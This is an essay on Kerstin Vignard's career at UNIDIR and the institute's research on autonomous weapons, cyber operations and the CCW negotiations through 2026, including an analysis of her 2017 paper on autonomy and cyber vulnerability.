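# Kerstin Vignard's career: from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory

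## Editor and deputy director at UNIDIR, from 1997

Kerstin Vignard is a specialist in international security policy. She worked at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva from 1997 to 2021, first as an editor and later as deputy to its directors. She then moved to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which works largely for the US government. Her career matters to the debate on artificial intelligence in weapons partly because she began leading UNIDIR's research on autonomy in weapons in 2013, a year before states opened their discussions of autonomous weapon systems. The Red Cross provisionally defines these as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. When those discussions began, Vignard had already edited an arms control journal for more than a decade, and several of its issues dealt with how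 new technology affects existing rules.

### The institute and the UN formats around it

The UN General Assembly created UNIDIR in 1980. The institute is autonomous within the UN so that its researchers can work outside the political constraints on other UN bodies. UNIDIR (2014) described itself as a bridge between researchers and governments. Its location in Geneva suits that role because the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms control negotiations, meets there. The institute's director reports to the General Assembly every year, and the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters also serves as its board of trustees.

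Governments and foundations pay for most of this voluntarily, and the funding has been precarious. The regular UN budget covered less than 15 per cent of UNIDIR's staff costs, according to the director's report for 2011–12 (United Nations, 2012). Donors still funded particular projects, but contributions to core staff and running costs were shrinking, and the director called the growing gap unsustainable. The institute has also stayed small, spending an average of close to $6 million a year from 2019 to 2021.

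Two UN formats recur in Vignard's work. The first is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. In their other role as the Secretary-General's advisers, UNIDIR's trustees recommended coordinated efforts on future autonomous systems in 2013. The UN summary of their advice lists the CCW as one possible forum, and states took up the subject there in 2014.

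The other format is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A limited number of states appoint experts, who meet in private and try to agree on a report. Because the group works by consensus, a single dispute can leave it without a report. The UN has used GGEs for subjects as different as disarmament education and illicit arms brokering. The groups on cyber security and the later group on autonomous weapons are separate bodies.

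### Posts and titles

Vignard earned a bachelor's degree at Hamline University and a master's degree in international relations at Syracuse University's Maxwell School in 1996. She was considering a career in public health when a practicum took her to Geneva, according to the Maxwell School's short alumni profile *What's in a Name?* (2018). There she watched diplomats negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. She was struck by the negotiators' skill and by how much personalities shaped both the outcome and its reception at home. She got a job at UNIDIR by networking.

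According to a professional profile on The Org, she started that job in 1997. The profile lists her as chief of projects and publications and editor in chief of the *UNIDIR NewsLetter* and its successor, *Disarmament Forum*, then as deputy director and chief of operations from March 2012 to July 2021.

UNIDIR had a deputy director before March 2012, Christiane Agboton-Johnson, whose biography appears under that title in *High-Level Segment (HLS) of Council 2008* (2008), a page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. She left at the end of February 2012, so the dates fit a direct succession by Vignard. But in *Opening Remarks*, at a seminar in The Hague in February 2013, Vignard (2013) introduced herself as chief of operations and editor in chief and did not mention a deputy's post. The United Nations (2022) recorded in the director's report for 2021 that UNIDIR had "re-established"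 the position of deputy director at D-1, a senior UN grade, so the post must have lapsed before then.

Vignard most likely did a deputy's work without holding the formal D-1 post. "Deputy to the director" is therefore the safer description, although the Maxwell School and others have used "deputy director". It is unclear exactly when the formal post lapsed.

Her duties have to be inferred from what she did. In The Hague she chaired the seminar, spoke for the institute and invited governments to discuss their research needs and possible projects with her. By 2018 she was leading UNIDIR's work on emerging security issues, including cyber security and artificial intelligence, and had advised UN expert groups on cyber security. So the job combined management with substantive research. The institute's core funding was already under strain when she took the job, which she held under Theresa Hitchens,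 Jarmo Sareva, Renata Dwan and, for a few months in 2021, Robin Geiss.

### *Disarmament Forum*

*Disarmament Forum* was UNIDIR's quarterly journal, published in English and French. Its first issue, *The New Security Debate* (1999), followed ten years of the institute's *NewsLetter*. Each issue covered one theme, with an opening comment by an invited expert, five to eight articles, and news of the institute's projects at the back. In The Hague, Vignard described its readers as arms control experts, officials, diplomats, academics and students. The printers' lines in the issues appear to record print runs. If so, the run was about 2,900 copies in late 2000 and about 4,600 in mid-2012.

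A 2009 author's note calls Vignard the journal's founder. The editor's note in the first issue bears the name Kerstin Hoffman. Vignard's name appears on the note by December 2000 at the latest, in UNIDIR's *NMD* (2000), an issue on American plans for national missile defence. Every issue carried a disclaimer that the articles were the sole responsibility of their authors. The contributors' arguments therefore show what the journal presented to diplomats, and only the notes and the one article that Vignard signed are evidence of her own views.

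That article appeared in the tenth-anniversary issue, UNIDIR's *Ideas for Peace and Security* (2009), for which the journal dropped its usual format and asked for short pieces, each on a single workable idea. Alyson Bailes, a visiting professor at the University of Iceland, asked whether arms control's difficulties were partly self-inflicted. She thought its supporters had done too little to connect it with development, peacebuilding or climate change. Alex Karl, a space engineer, argued for "rules of the road" for space, partly on technical grounds. Shielding protected satellites from debris up to about 2 centimetres across, and operators could steer around pieces larger than about 10 centimetres because ground stations could track them, but satellites had little defence against anything in between.

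Vignard wrote about disarmament education for young children, starting from playground rules such as sharing, keeping promises and not bullying. She observed that parents constantly repeat these rules to their children but excuse their own leaders from them, saying the world is complicated. She agreed that it is, and that some will break the rules, but didn't think this was a reason to expect less of governments. She argued that schools and parents should teach children how to think about security and let them reach their own conclusions. Her argument is a moral appeal, and she offered no evidence that such teaching changes what states do.

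The article also shows that Vignard was familiar with the GGE format early on. It draws on a group that the Secretary-General convened in 2001 to study disarmament education. Vignard recalled that its chairman, the Mexican diplomat Miguel Marín Bosch, had "challenged us" to reach children as well as students, which suggests that she was present. UNIDIR did take part, as it reported in *Education for Disarmament* (2001).

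### Technology in the journal

None of the eight pieces in the anniversary issue was about cyber operations or autonomous weapons. The journal had begun covering military technology some years earlier, with UNIDIR's *(R)evolution in Military Affairs* (2001). American strategists had used that phrase since about 1990 for the change that precision weapons, sensors and fast communications were bringing to warfare. Most of the debate concerned the battlefield, but Vignard asked the contributors what the change meant for arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament.

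Michael Clarke, of King's College London, saw two problems for arms control. The first was that Cold War arms control had relied on a rough symmetry, since both sides held comparable categories of weapon that a treaty could limit, and the United States was now pulling so far ahead that this symmetry was disappearing. The second was that the decisive technologies, including software and communications, came mostly from civilian industry, so very few were still purely military. He also expected that an innovation that had once taken twenty or thirty years to find a military use, and perhaps ten more to enter service, might in future take about ten years and then two or three.

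The attacks of 11 September 2001 came just as the issue was going to press, and Vignard focused her editor's note on them. She pointed out that nearly all the authors had written before the attacks, and that each had warned that weaker opponents would answer high-tech weapons with asymmetric means. She listed terrorism, cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction. She also openly criticized Washington, writing of a "fervent belief in high-tech solutions" and of increasingly unilateral American moves before the attacks.

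Six years later Vignard devoted a whole issue, UNIDIR's *ICTs and International Security* (2007), to information technology, and her tone was more reserved. The first GGE on the subject had met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. According to A. A. Streltsov, who had been in the Russian delegation, the main obstacle was the question of whether existing international law, including the law of armed conflict, sufficiently covers hostile uses of information technology for political and military ends. Russia had first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998 and wanted a new international legal document.

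In her editor's note, Vignard wrote that governments, companies and others had little shared understanding of terms such as cyberterrorism and disagreed about whether existing law was adequate. Andrey Krutskikh, the Russian diplomat who had chaired the failed group, named the same two obstacles in his opening comment. Vignard did not take a side on the legal question. She presented the issue as a range of perspectives for discussion, and it included articles by Myriam Dunn Cavelty on protecting critical infrastructure and Maura Conway on terrorism and internet governance. In April 2008 UNIDIR held a two-day conference in Geneva on the same subject, and Vignard chaired the opening session, where Krutskikh spoke, according to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Information & Communication Technologies and International Security* (2008).

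The journal returned to the field in UNIDIR's *Confronting cyberconflict* (2012), its last issue for 2011, published in May 2012. Vignard's note has a plainer thesis this time. She set the "doomsday hype" aside and described cyberconflict as ordinary conflict with the newest weapons available. She wrote that it was hard to regulate because it exploits networks that civilians use every day, and because the number of possible actors, from governments to unwitting owners of computers, had grown enormously. The first point takes up the problem of civilian technology that Clarke raised in 2001. She added that technology often runs ahead of legal, definitional and ethical debate.

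In the opening article, Nils Melzer, a former legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote that nobody now seemed to contest that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations within an ongoing war. He argued that a weapon falls under the law because of the context in which it is used, not its precise nature. He cited Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether the use of a new weapon would break international law.

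Lawyers broadly agreed that a cyber operation counts as an "attack" in the legal sense if it leads to death, injury or destruction, but they disagreed about whether operations that only disable something also count. Melzer found both answers unsatisfactory, because it would be odd if shutting down a country's air defences were not an attack, and equally odd if blocking an online shop were one. He proposed looking beyond the word "attack", because the legal restraints cover hostilities in general.

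The next issue, *Agent of change* (2012), was about the Chemical Weapons Convention. Alexander Kelle of the University of Bath edited it as the journal's first guest editor. In her note, Vignard applied her point about the speed of technology to the convention. She argued that scientific advances would make it more relevant than many people realised, but only if it adapted, and that treaty bodies are not known for reacting quickly. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford wrote that the line between the chemical and biological weapons treaties was blurring, because chemists had learned to synthesise simple viruses and manufacturers were using living organisms to make chemicals. The two treaties had very different systems for reviewing science, and Dando doubted that either used its system well.

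This is the last issue that can be traced. Vignard announced another, on the economics of peacebuilding, and in February 2013 she still called *Disarmament Forum* the institute's quarterly journal. It is not clear why the journal ended. A lack of money is a plausible reason, since the core contributions that were shrinking in 2012 also supported UNIDIR's publications, but no known statement by the institute links the journal's end to funding.

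## UNIDIR's research programme on autonomy in weapons, from 2013

UNIDIR started its project "The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies" in 2013. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on the development of "lethal autonomous robots". Campaigners wanted a ban, while others preferred national self-regulation or waiting. Many governments were unsure what they needed to know to choose among these options, and UNIDIR wrote its papers for these governments.

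### The programme and its leadership

The project belonged to a larger research programme whose name changed. In 2014 UNIDIR filed the project under "security and society". In the director's report for 2016, it came under "emerging security issues", together with cyber security and outer space. UNIDIR's website now credits the series, including its second paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), to a "Security and Technology Programme". None of the five programmes in the 2016 report had that name, so the credit uses a later label.

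Vignard was still leading this work in 2018. Giacomo Persi Paoli was programme lead by December 2021, five months after she left the institute. He may have taken over before she left, but the date is unclear.

The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the first two papers, and Canada, Germany and Ireland contributed to later ones. UNIDIR chose to give states "insights and conceptual frameworks" rather than specific policy recommendations. That was probably prudent as well as principled, since some of its funders were promoting their own positions in the CCW.

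The papers on framing, human control, accidents and definitions do not name a drafter. The acknowledgements of the first three list Vignard only as a participant in the expert meetings that informed them, and UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views. As project leader she presumably approved the approach, but the papers do not show which passages, if any, she wrote.

Her spoken contributions are just as hard to recover. UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014) includes an agenda that lists her opening remarks at an October 2014 event, but not the text of those remarks. UNIDIR also made annual statements in the CCW, but no text or recording of her speaking at a CCW meeting has been found.

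### The 2014 framing paper

The series opened in May 2014 with *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, which grew out of a three-day expert meeting that March. The participants included Vignard, Heyns, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews.

At the time, people usually placed weapons on a spectrum running from remote control through automatic systems to full autonomy. UNIDIR found the spectrum clear enough at the lower end but of little use further up, because experts could not agree where even existing weapons belonged. For example, many reports described C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic, while others claimed that a person took part in every engagement.

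UNIDIR treated autonomy as a characteristic of particular functions rather than as a kind of object. An aircraft might navigate by itself but leave the choice of target to a person, and its operators might be able to switch the autonomous feature on or off. Whether the aircraft "is autonomous" therefore depends on which function is meant. Few people object to autonomous navigation, some are uneasy about autonomous target selection, and the decision to use force causes the greatest concern. The Red Cross had already begun to use the term "critical functions" for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

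Even for one function, how much autonomy a system has depends on other things. UNIDIR listed seven variables, based on unpublished work by Hammond. It then contrasted weapons such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship against missiles at close range, with highly autonomous weapons in a city. It did not take the two cases through the whole list, but the comparison would look roughly like this:

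| Variable | Ship's defensive gun at sea | Highly autonomous weapon in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and plans: who sets them, and does anyone approve the plan? | People set one narrow goal, and there is hardly any plan to make | People may set a broad goal and leave the weapon to work out how to reach it |
| Predictability of its actions | High, with few possible actions and simple surroundings | Low, with many possible actions and surroundings that keep changing |
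| Communication: how precise and how frequent? | Operators can choose precise settings in advance | Vague orders need interpreting, and contact may fail |
| Depth of reasoning | Shallow: an object's speed and course reveal most of what matters | Deep: the weapon must tell fighters from civilians and weigh likely civilian harm |
| Sensors and the ability to combine their data | Radar looks for a fast object in fairly empty space | Several sensors must make sense of crowds, walls and traffic |
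| Limits on location and surroundings | A short range around the ship | A boundary is possible, but civilians live and move inside it |
| Functions | Detecting, tracking and firing at missiles | Navigating, searching, selecting targets and firing |

The two weapons differ least in the last row. Both can select a target and fire at it, so a rule based only on critical functions would treat them alike. UNIDIR therefore wanted states to discuss the functions of concern together with how the variables interact. For instance, simple surroundings reduce the reasoning a weapon needs and make it more predictable.

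UNIDIR attributed the acceptance of the naval guns to three facts: they fire at objects and not at people, they are defensive, and they operate in uncluttered surroundings. Only the last is clearly among the seven variables, though UNIDIR called the list an initial one and its next paper added the type of target. UNIDIR also gave little evidence that the guns were accepted. The US Navy had used the Phalanx since 1980 with little public debate, but that may be because people had never heard of it.

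UNIDIR offered governments four considerations, the first of which was to examine the variables. Another was to look at what drives military interest. Armed forces hoped to save money, protect their own personnel and react faster, but UNIDIR questioned some of these hopes. An autonomous system might require software developers instead of mechanics, and the army would have to compete with private companies to hire them. Letting machines make attack decisions also ran against the trend in many armed forces towards centralised command.

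UNIDIR also advised states to consider the consequences of using the technology as well as the technology itself. It reported a concern that armed forces might first use autonomous weapons in empty environments and gradually move them into crowded ones, perhaps without a new weapon review.

The remaining consideration was a warning about how states defined their concern. The word "lethal" could exclude weapons that attack only equipment, or police robots that fire rubber bullets. Having a human "in the loop" also guaranteed little. Article 36 (2014) gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information.

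The paper's main procedural advice was therefore to discuss critical functions first and leave definitions for later. Incompatible definitions already existed, and UNIDIR expected reconciling them to take a long time. It also feared that states would settle too early on a definition based on technical features, which others could then easily circumvent.

### Human control, accidents and definitions

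UNIDIR's second paper was about meaningful human control. Article 36 had coined the phrase and applied it to individual attacks, but others soon used it without that limit. UNIDIR pointed out that demanding control over a weapon system is different from demanding control over its critical functions or over each attack. People also disagreed about whether an operator must make every decision to attack, or whether designers could provide enough control in advance by making a weapon reliable and predictable.

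UNIDIR nevertheless saw advantages in the idea. Diplomats without technical training could discuss it, and it fitted the law of armed conflict, which holds people responsible for decisions. States might not need an exact definition, since existing treaties use terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

UNIDIR also asked harder, practical questions about how anyone could keep control when an enemy jams communications, or when machines on both sides act faster than people can follow. It considered time limits on autonomous operation, which have a precedent in the 1907 Hague rules on unanchored sea mines. But a system might reactivate itself whenever its time ran out, and it would be difficult to check whether a weapon beyond radio range had stopped acting autonomously.

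In Washington, the Center for a New American Security welcomed the paper as an important contribution in a 2014 notice, *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control*. Later criticism has focused on the idea's vagueness. According to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, the concept gained support at once because it is intuitively appealing, but nobody knows what it means in practice. UNIDIR had largely conceded this in 2014, when it called the concept an approach to discussion and not a solution. The phrase "meaningful human control" is still used, including in the title of *Autonomous weapons*, a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross published in November 2026.

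UNIDIR then published papers on ethics and on the maritime environment. In the ethics paper, it argued that ethics and social values are close to the core of the debate, and that legal and technical discussion alone would not produce sound policy. The sea was an obvious case to study because it is an attractive place to test autonomous systems, as the framing paper had noted.

UNIDIR's fifth paper, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), was a bigger change in approach. It examined what happens when a machine does not behave as its designers and operators intended, while most of the debate had concerned who is responsible when a machine selects and attacks a target. The paper relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". In a complex system, hidden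 connections make it hard to see which part has failed. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so a fault in one immediately affects the next. Small errors can then grow into disasters before the operators understand them. UNIDIR cited the Chernobyl reactor, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, all of which failed despite careful planning and backup systems.

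UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to have both properties and concluded that accidents were inevitable. It also doubted the popular remedy of having people and machines work as a team. Aerospace research had shown that more autonomy can increase operators' workload and make them less aware of what the system is doing. This is a serious problem for meaningful human control, because a person may have formal authority over a weapon but be unable to intervene in time. The argument relies on analogies with other industries, since few if any weapons in service were autonomous in a general sense, but those industries have strong reasons to prevent accidents.

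John Borrie, a senior researcher at UNIDIR, seems to have contributed most to this part of the programme. He spoke on catastrophic accidents at the October 2014 event that Vignard opened. In *Unintentional risks*, a set of slides for another UNIDIR event, Borrie (2016) asked whether meaningful human control has a safety dimension. This makes him more likely than Vignard to be the paper's main author, although the paper credits neither of them with writing it.

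By 2017 UNIDIR could no longer leave definitions aside, because states had created the GGE on autonomous weapons and asked it to consider a working definition. UNIDIR wrote its sixth paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), to support that work. It found three approaches in use, which defined autonomous weapons by their technology, by the role left to people, or by the tasks handed to the machine. UNIDIR argued that these were compatible if states took them in the right order. States should first agree on the role they want people to keep, then identify the tasks where autonomy threatens that role, and only then discuss technical features. UNIDIR's 2014 advice had started with functions instead of the human role.

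UNIDIR also explained more fully why technical definitions fail. New technology quickly makes them out of date. A rule that allowed defensive systems and restricted offensive ones would be hard to maintain, because the two can be physically identical and differ only in when their users permit them to fire. A driverless supply convoy with a gun for self-defence might fall outside a definition of autonomous weapons, because its main purpose is to carry supplies.

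The paper then examined definitions that governments were using. The Dutch definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and UNIDIR thought this might include very few systems. The project avoided giving policy advice, but it still criticised a donor here, as the Netherlands had helped to fund its earlier papers. The American definition depended on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. UNIDIR saw a loophole in this too. If a commander designated a whole area, or a class as broad as "vehicles", as the target, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous even though it behaved autonomously.

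The series later covered cyber operations, in its seventh paper, and then artificial intelligence. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) introduced AI and machine learning to readers without technical training. In a companion paper that year, UNIDIR explained that algorithmic bias comes in many types, which call for different standards and remedies.

In a review of its research for the GGE, UNIDIR (2021) kept its central idea from 2014, repeating that autonomy is not a yes-or-no characteristic and distinguishing it from intelligence. By then the GGE had considered a "technology-neutral approach" that would tie the definition of autonomy to the human element. This is close to what UNIDIR had recommended, but the Red Cross and Article 36 had been advocating a similar approach, so the institute's own influence is hard to isolate.

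### Did the approach favour delay?

One can object that this patience suited the states that wanted no new rules. A government that opposes a treaty can always ask for more discussion of variables and concepts, and it can justify the delay by citing a respected UN institute's advice against early definitions. In 2017 UNIDIR itself observed that some states seemed reluctant to discuss a broad definition, perhaps because they feared it would cast doubt on weapons they already had or would soon have.

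UNIDIR replied that a bad early definition could be worse than none. Its examples make a good case against technical definitions, but they do not show that states had to put off every kind of definition. The Red Cross's functional definition was available in 2014, and UNIDIR later described it as simple enough for broad agreement and independent of any particular technology. The loophole in the American definition shows that states can evade non-technical definitions too, so if the risk of evasion were reason enough to wait, states would never adopt any definition.

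The 2017 paper partly met the objection by separating definition from regulation. States could first adopt a broad definition of autonomous weapons and then decide which of them needed regulation, so agreeing to the definition would not commit a government to banning anything it owned. This was a fairly firm proposal about procedure for a project that had said it would not recommend policy.

Later events suggest that definitions were not the main obstacle. Under the GGE's consensus rule, a state could delay the talks without an argument from UNIDIR. By 2026 the group had a detailed draft that many governments were ready to negotiate on, but the talks still stalled over whether to negotiate at all.

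### The CCW talks at the end of 2026

In 2023 the CCW's member states told the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held this view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

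The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold presented as evidence of broad support for international controls.

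The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, not to negotiate a treaty, and made no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.

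Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By this account, a clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol. Supporters of the protocol then weakened their text step by step to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on the last day, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and an hour and a half later the draft contained neither.

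Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to work outside the CCW. The states that stay have two more years to produce an instrument. Its content and legal status are undecided, and any one of those states can still block it.

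## The 2017 paper on autonomous weapons and cyber operations

In late 2017 UNIDIR published the seventh paper in its series, on how autonomous weapons and cyber operations affect each other. The acknowledgements name Kerstin Vignard as the drafter, so the paper is the fullest evidence of her own reasoning about AI. However, UNIDIR took sole responsibility for the views, and Vignard drew on an expert meeting the institute held in November 2015. The participants included Nils Melzer, who had written on cyberconflict for *Disarmament Forum*, Richard Moyes of Article 36, John Borrie and the philosopher Patrick Lin. UNIDIR thanked Lin in particular for moderating the meeting and drawing its results together, so some of the ideas may have come from him.

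### Two UN discussions with little contact

States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were discussing autonomous weapons almost entirely as physical objects. Vignard pointed out that armed forces also wanted autonomy in cyber operations, for many of the same reasons, such as faster reactions. States discussed cyber security in separate meetings. Both forums used the Group of Governmental Experts format, but the CCW's version was larger and more open than usual.

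| | Autonomous weapons | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|
| On the UN agenda | Since 2014, in the CCW | Since 1998, in the General Assembly |
| Who took part | The treaty's member states, with invited experts and campaigners | Experts from 15 to 25 states, with no observers, not even other governments |
| Main subjects | The law of armed conflict, responsibility for attacks, weapon reviews, human control | How international law applies, norms for responsible states, measures to build trust and skills |
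| Outside pressure | Strong, from campaigners, scientists and some companies | Very little on questions of international security |
| Results by late 2017 | A formal expert group that was about to start work | Agreed reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and failures in 2005 and 2017 |

Governments usually sent officials from different sections of their foreign ministries, so the same country could take part in both discussions without connecting them. Vignard worried that each group treated its own technology as if it were developing in isolation, and that neither would examine how the two interact. In late 2016, however, the CCW's members called for more attention to the risks that cyber operations pose to autonomous weapons.

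The US Department of Defense had noticed the issue earlier but set it aside, excluding cyber systems from its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. According to people familiar with the drafting, whom Vignard did not name, this was a practical choice, because dealing with cyber would have delayed a policy the department needed urgently.

### What the two fields share

Vignard first listed what the two fields have in common, starting with software. She argued that code makes a weapon autonomous, and that in this respect a robot resembles a program that exists only on a network. She also wrote that machine learning will distinguish autonomous weapons from automated ones. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the series. The Phalanx gun can select and fire at a missile without machine learning, yet it would fit the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon that Vignard quoted in the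 same paper. Her statement works better as a prediction about future weapons than as a definition.

Private companies dominate both fields. Michael Clarke had made a similar observation about military technology in *Disarmament Forum* in 2001. Vignard added that companies had also started to propose rules. Microsoft, for example, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017. Neither UN discussion gave companies a formal role.

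The fields differed more in who could use the technology. People tended to assume that criminals and armed groups could not obtain sophisticated autonomous weapons, though they might build crude ones from commercial parts. Such groups were already active in cyber operations and were selling newly discovered software flaws in a growing market. They might therefore be able to interfere with autonomous weapons that they could not build themselves.

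This makes traditional arms control difficult. Under export controls, groups of states agree on lists of sensitive goods and restrict their sale, but anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it anywhere. Vignard expected such lists to be out of date before states had agreed on them. States also cannot list a flaw that only its finder knows about. When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, tried to restrict intrusion software, they accidentally hampered legitimate security research. Vignard suggested that governments study failures of this kind. She also criticized governments that secretly stockpile software flaws for their own use. In 2017 hackers stole and leaked a tool that a government agency had developed, and it was then used in the WannaCry ransomware.

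Testing and verification were the last shared problem. A weapon review assumes that the weapon will not change afterward, which may not be true of a system that continues to learn after deployment. Inspectors who once counted missiles would have to judge whether code was military, and states and companies were unlikely to show it to them. Vignard suggested that distributed ledgers such as blockchain might help. They would not solve this problem, because a ledger shows only whether anyone has altered a record, not whether the record was complete in the first place or what the code is for.

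### How autonomous weapons and cyber operations interact

The first interaction Vignard described is a kind of arms race. Cyber operations are an obvious countermeasure to weapons that depend on software, so more autonomous weapons would increase interest in cyber operations. Better protection for the weapons would then lead to more sophisticated attacks. Vignard thought this could be destabilising because states had not yet agreed on how to behave in either field.

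In her heading, she also mentioned the reverse effect, cyber operations driving autonomy in weapons, but she hardly developed it beyond a footnote on jamming. Some people argue that if an enemy can cut a weapon's communications, the weapon needs more autonomy to carry on without them.

Vignard then discussed accidents that can happen when fast automated systems interact. Trading programs sometimes cause "flash crashes" on stock markets even though each program is following its own logic correctly. She feared that military systems might escalate in the same way before anyone could intervene, and called this a "flash conflict".

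In 2011 two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a developmental biology book that normally cost less than $40. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices climb for more than a week and worked out the rules behind them, which he explained in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, the competitor's program set its price at 1.270589 times that new price. Eisen suspected that this second seller had no copy and needed a margin to buy one if a customer placed an order.

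Multiplying the two factors gives about 1.268, so the prices rose by almost 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a $40 book takes about eight weeks to pass $23 million. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day the cheaper seller cut the price to $106.23.

Much of this carries over to armed forces. Neither program malfunctioned, and only their combination caused the spiral. Prices rose even though one seller always undercut the other, because they keep rising as long as the product of the two sellers' pricing factors is greater than 1. Similarly, a country whose systems always respond slightly less strongly than the enemy last acted could still be drawn into escalation if the enemy's systems respond much more strongly each time. Correcting the result did not remove the cause either. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price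 back at $237.19 on 23 April, which suggests that the seller had reset the price and left the rule in place.

The analogy is weak on speed, Vignard's main concern. According to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, which she cited, the programs seemed to check prices only once a day. The sellers had time to intervene but weren't looking. Flash crashes are a better example of machines acting too fast for people to intervene.

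War also differs from bookselling in other ways. The sellers' programs could read each other's exact prices, while a weapon has to infer an enemy's actions from sensor data and may get them wrong. Weapons run out of ammunition, so they can't escalate indefinitely as prices can, and a strike can't be reversed like a price increase. Most importantly, commanders on both sides would first have to let machines use force without human approval. Vignard gave no case in which military systems had escalated like this. The bookselling example shows that such a spiral is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is in war.

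Vignard added that an enemy could set off a flash conflict deliberately. Eisen had a similar thought about the booksellers, whose prices he could predict to five digits. A flash incident could also happen within one country's forces if systems from different suppliers reacted badly to each other. Using the same code everywhere would reduce that risk, but a flaw in it would then affect every weapon. Vignard left it to governments to balance these two risks.

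The longest part of the paper covers the vulnerability of autonomous weapons to cyber attack. Vignard started with existing weapons and saw no reason why autonomous ones would be safer. After a review in 2014, the Pentagon's head of weapons testing, Michael Gilmore, concluded that nearly all the American systems tested had significant weaknesses. Malicious software could also cause physical damage, as Stuxnet had already done when it destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

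She thought autonomy would make some of these problems worse. A weapon that operates for long periods without contact gives an attacker more time, and its owners may not be able to tell that something is wrong, let alone repair it or call it back. Attackers can also mislead the learning software. Changes to a road sign that are too small for a person to notice can cause a driverless car to misread it, and an enemy might use the same principle to make a weapon misidentify its targets. Even one successful attack could lead a country to ground a whole class of weapons while it investigated.

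Armed forces want AI partly because it can find solutions that people would miss. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo, a program developed by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts called "non-human". Vignard's most original argument was that operators who are used to such surprises lose one of the signs that a weapon has failed or that an enemy has taken control of it. A person watching the weapon may then have the time and authority to stop it but not know when to do so.

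### Why Vignard wanted to keep the talks separate

The definition of autonomous weapons that states chose would determine whether the CCW talks covered cyber operations. The Red Cross definition did not exclude them, while the American directive did. Vignard warned that even if states left cyber operations out, any agreement on human control over weapons could have normative or even legal consequences for autonomous cyber operations.

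Despite this, Vignard concluded that the two discussions should not merge, because cyber operations challenge basic concepts of the UN Charter, such as "territory" and "armed attack". Physical weapons, she wrote, "do not pose these difficulties". The Charter prohibits force against another state's territorial integrity and recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack. A missile that crosses a border and destroys a building fits these terms, but a cyber operation may pass through computers in several countries and disable a service without breaking anything.

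An attack with a physical weapon can also be hard to attribute. In one of Vignard's scenarios, an attacker takes over an autonomous weapon and turns it on civilians or on its owner's allies. The victims would have to work out who had attacked them and whether the owner was responsible. A stronger practical reason for separate talks is that both groups worked by consensus, so a merged group would have inherited the disputes of both.

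Vignard said less about how the discussions should inform each other. She asked policymakers to stay aware of the connections and advised governments to bring in more experts on computer science and AI. She did not propose joint meetings or any other regular exchange. Amandeep Gill, the diplomat who chaired the CCW group in 2017 and 2018, was interested in the subject. His *Changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* later examined several forums that deal with digital threats to security.

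### The paper's claims in 2026

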